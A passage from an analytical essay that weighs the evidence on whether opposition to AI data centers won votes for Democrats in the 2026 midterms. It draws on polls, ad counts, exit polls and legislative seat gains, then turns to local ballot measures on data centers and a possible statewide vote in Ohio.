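In the midterms, Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won after promising a complete pause on new projects. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Talking Points Memo made the broader claim in the headline *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

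Democrats also won in many places for other reasons. By November 5 they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, the second-largest gain for either party since 2016, Bonatesta reports. They had gained seats in 54 chambers in 33 states, and Republicans had not gained seats in any chamber. A swing that broad suggests a national cause, such as opinion of the president, which would have helped candidates who attacked data centers even if they had not done so.

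The largest gains were in North Carolina (23 seats), Indiana (19) and Missouri (18), and at least Missouri had fierce local fights over data centers. But the size of a state's gains doesn't settle the question, because the number of seats a party can gain also depends on how many there are and how many are close.

Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) argues that data centers probably did not flip many votes, although Democrats featured them constantly in their ads. It cites a count by the Tech Oversight Project, a group run by former Democratic staff members, of 136 races for Congress or governor in which paid ads attacked technology companies or their allies. These included 74% of the House seats Democrats were trying hardest to flip. Because parties choose their messages and targets together, simply comparing races with and without these ads would mostly show where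 Democrats already expected to do well.

In POLITICO's October poll, few voters knew where their own House candidate stood on data centers, although 579 campaign ads had mentioned the subject. Voters can't reward a position they don't know about, so this limits how many votes the issue could have moved. If a quarter of voters in a hypothetical district knew the candidates' positions, and one in 25 of those switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of them, the Democrat would gain 1 point and the Republican would lose 1. That 2-point change in the margin could decide a close race, but it could not account for much of an 11-point lead like the one Emerson found for Democrats nationally.

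Measures of how much voters cared about AI and data centers differ. In a March 2026 study by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance to voters. In the November exit polls, more than half of voters counted data centers among their top issues, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Three things could explain the difference. The campaign may have made the issue more important to voters, since most of the advertising came after March. Voters may also care more about data centers, which they connect with their power bills, than about AI. And a voter can call data centers a top issue when a pollster brings them up, yet still rank AI 30th on a list of 40 issues.

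The exit poll answer has the same weakness that Graham and Coppock found in questions about whether an issue changes people's votes. A loyal Democrat who heard her candidate attack data centers all autumn can truthfully say they were a top issue, even though she would have voted for him anyway. To find votes that changed, a pollster would need to look for people who had intended to vote Republican and changed their minds.

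Another exit poll, by Hart Research for Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Voters who prefer a party tend to prefer it on most issues, so part of that advantage only reflects the Democrats' good year. Climate Power also has an interest in telling Democrats that the issue wins votes.

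The evidence supports a large effect on city councils that had approved a particular project, and at most a small one on Congress and the governorships. Texas is the most likely exception, because Hinojosa made a complete pause a central promise. But the candidates differed less than that promise suggests, because the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had also urged legislators to regulate data centers aggressively. The fall in the shares of AI and data center companies after her victory shows that investors expected new rules, but it doesn't show why Texans voted for her.

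Stokes's method could give a better answer. A researcher could map every proposed data center, add precinct results from 2022 and 2026, and check whether Republicans lost more ground near the sites than in similar precincts elsewhere. If the losses were the same in both groups, the national swing would be enough to explain them.

### Regulating AI

All 49 measures were local and dealt with buildings, land, taxes and bonds, not the regulation of AI itself. By August, only two statewide measures on data centers had been introduced, according to Ballotpedia (2026). These votes therefore can't test the broad support for regulation found in polls such as Annenberg's. The success of the local polls doesn't show that polls on regulation would also predict votes, because a town that bans a building gives up one project, while a law on AI could affect products that its voters use every day. In Robinson,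 Sides and Warshaw's comparison of polls and ballot measures, broad majorities for a policy in the abstract were also the ones that shrank most.

Ohio may hold a statewide vote in 2027. The campaign group Conserve Ohio is trying to put a state constitutional amendment on the ballot that would prohibit data centers using more than 25 megawatts, and nine Ohio communities have already passed local versions. A statewide vote would include the towns where nobody organized a petition, which would remove the main weakness of the 2026 comparison. People who live beside a proposed site and people a hundred miles from one would also vote on the same text, so the precinct results would show how much distance matters to voters.
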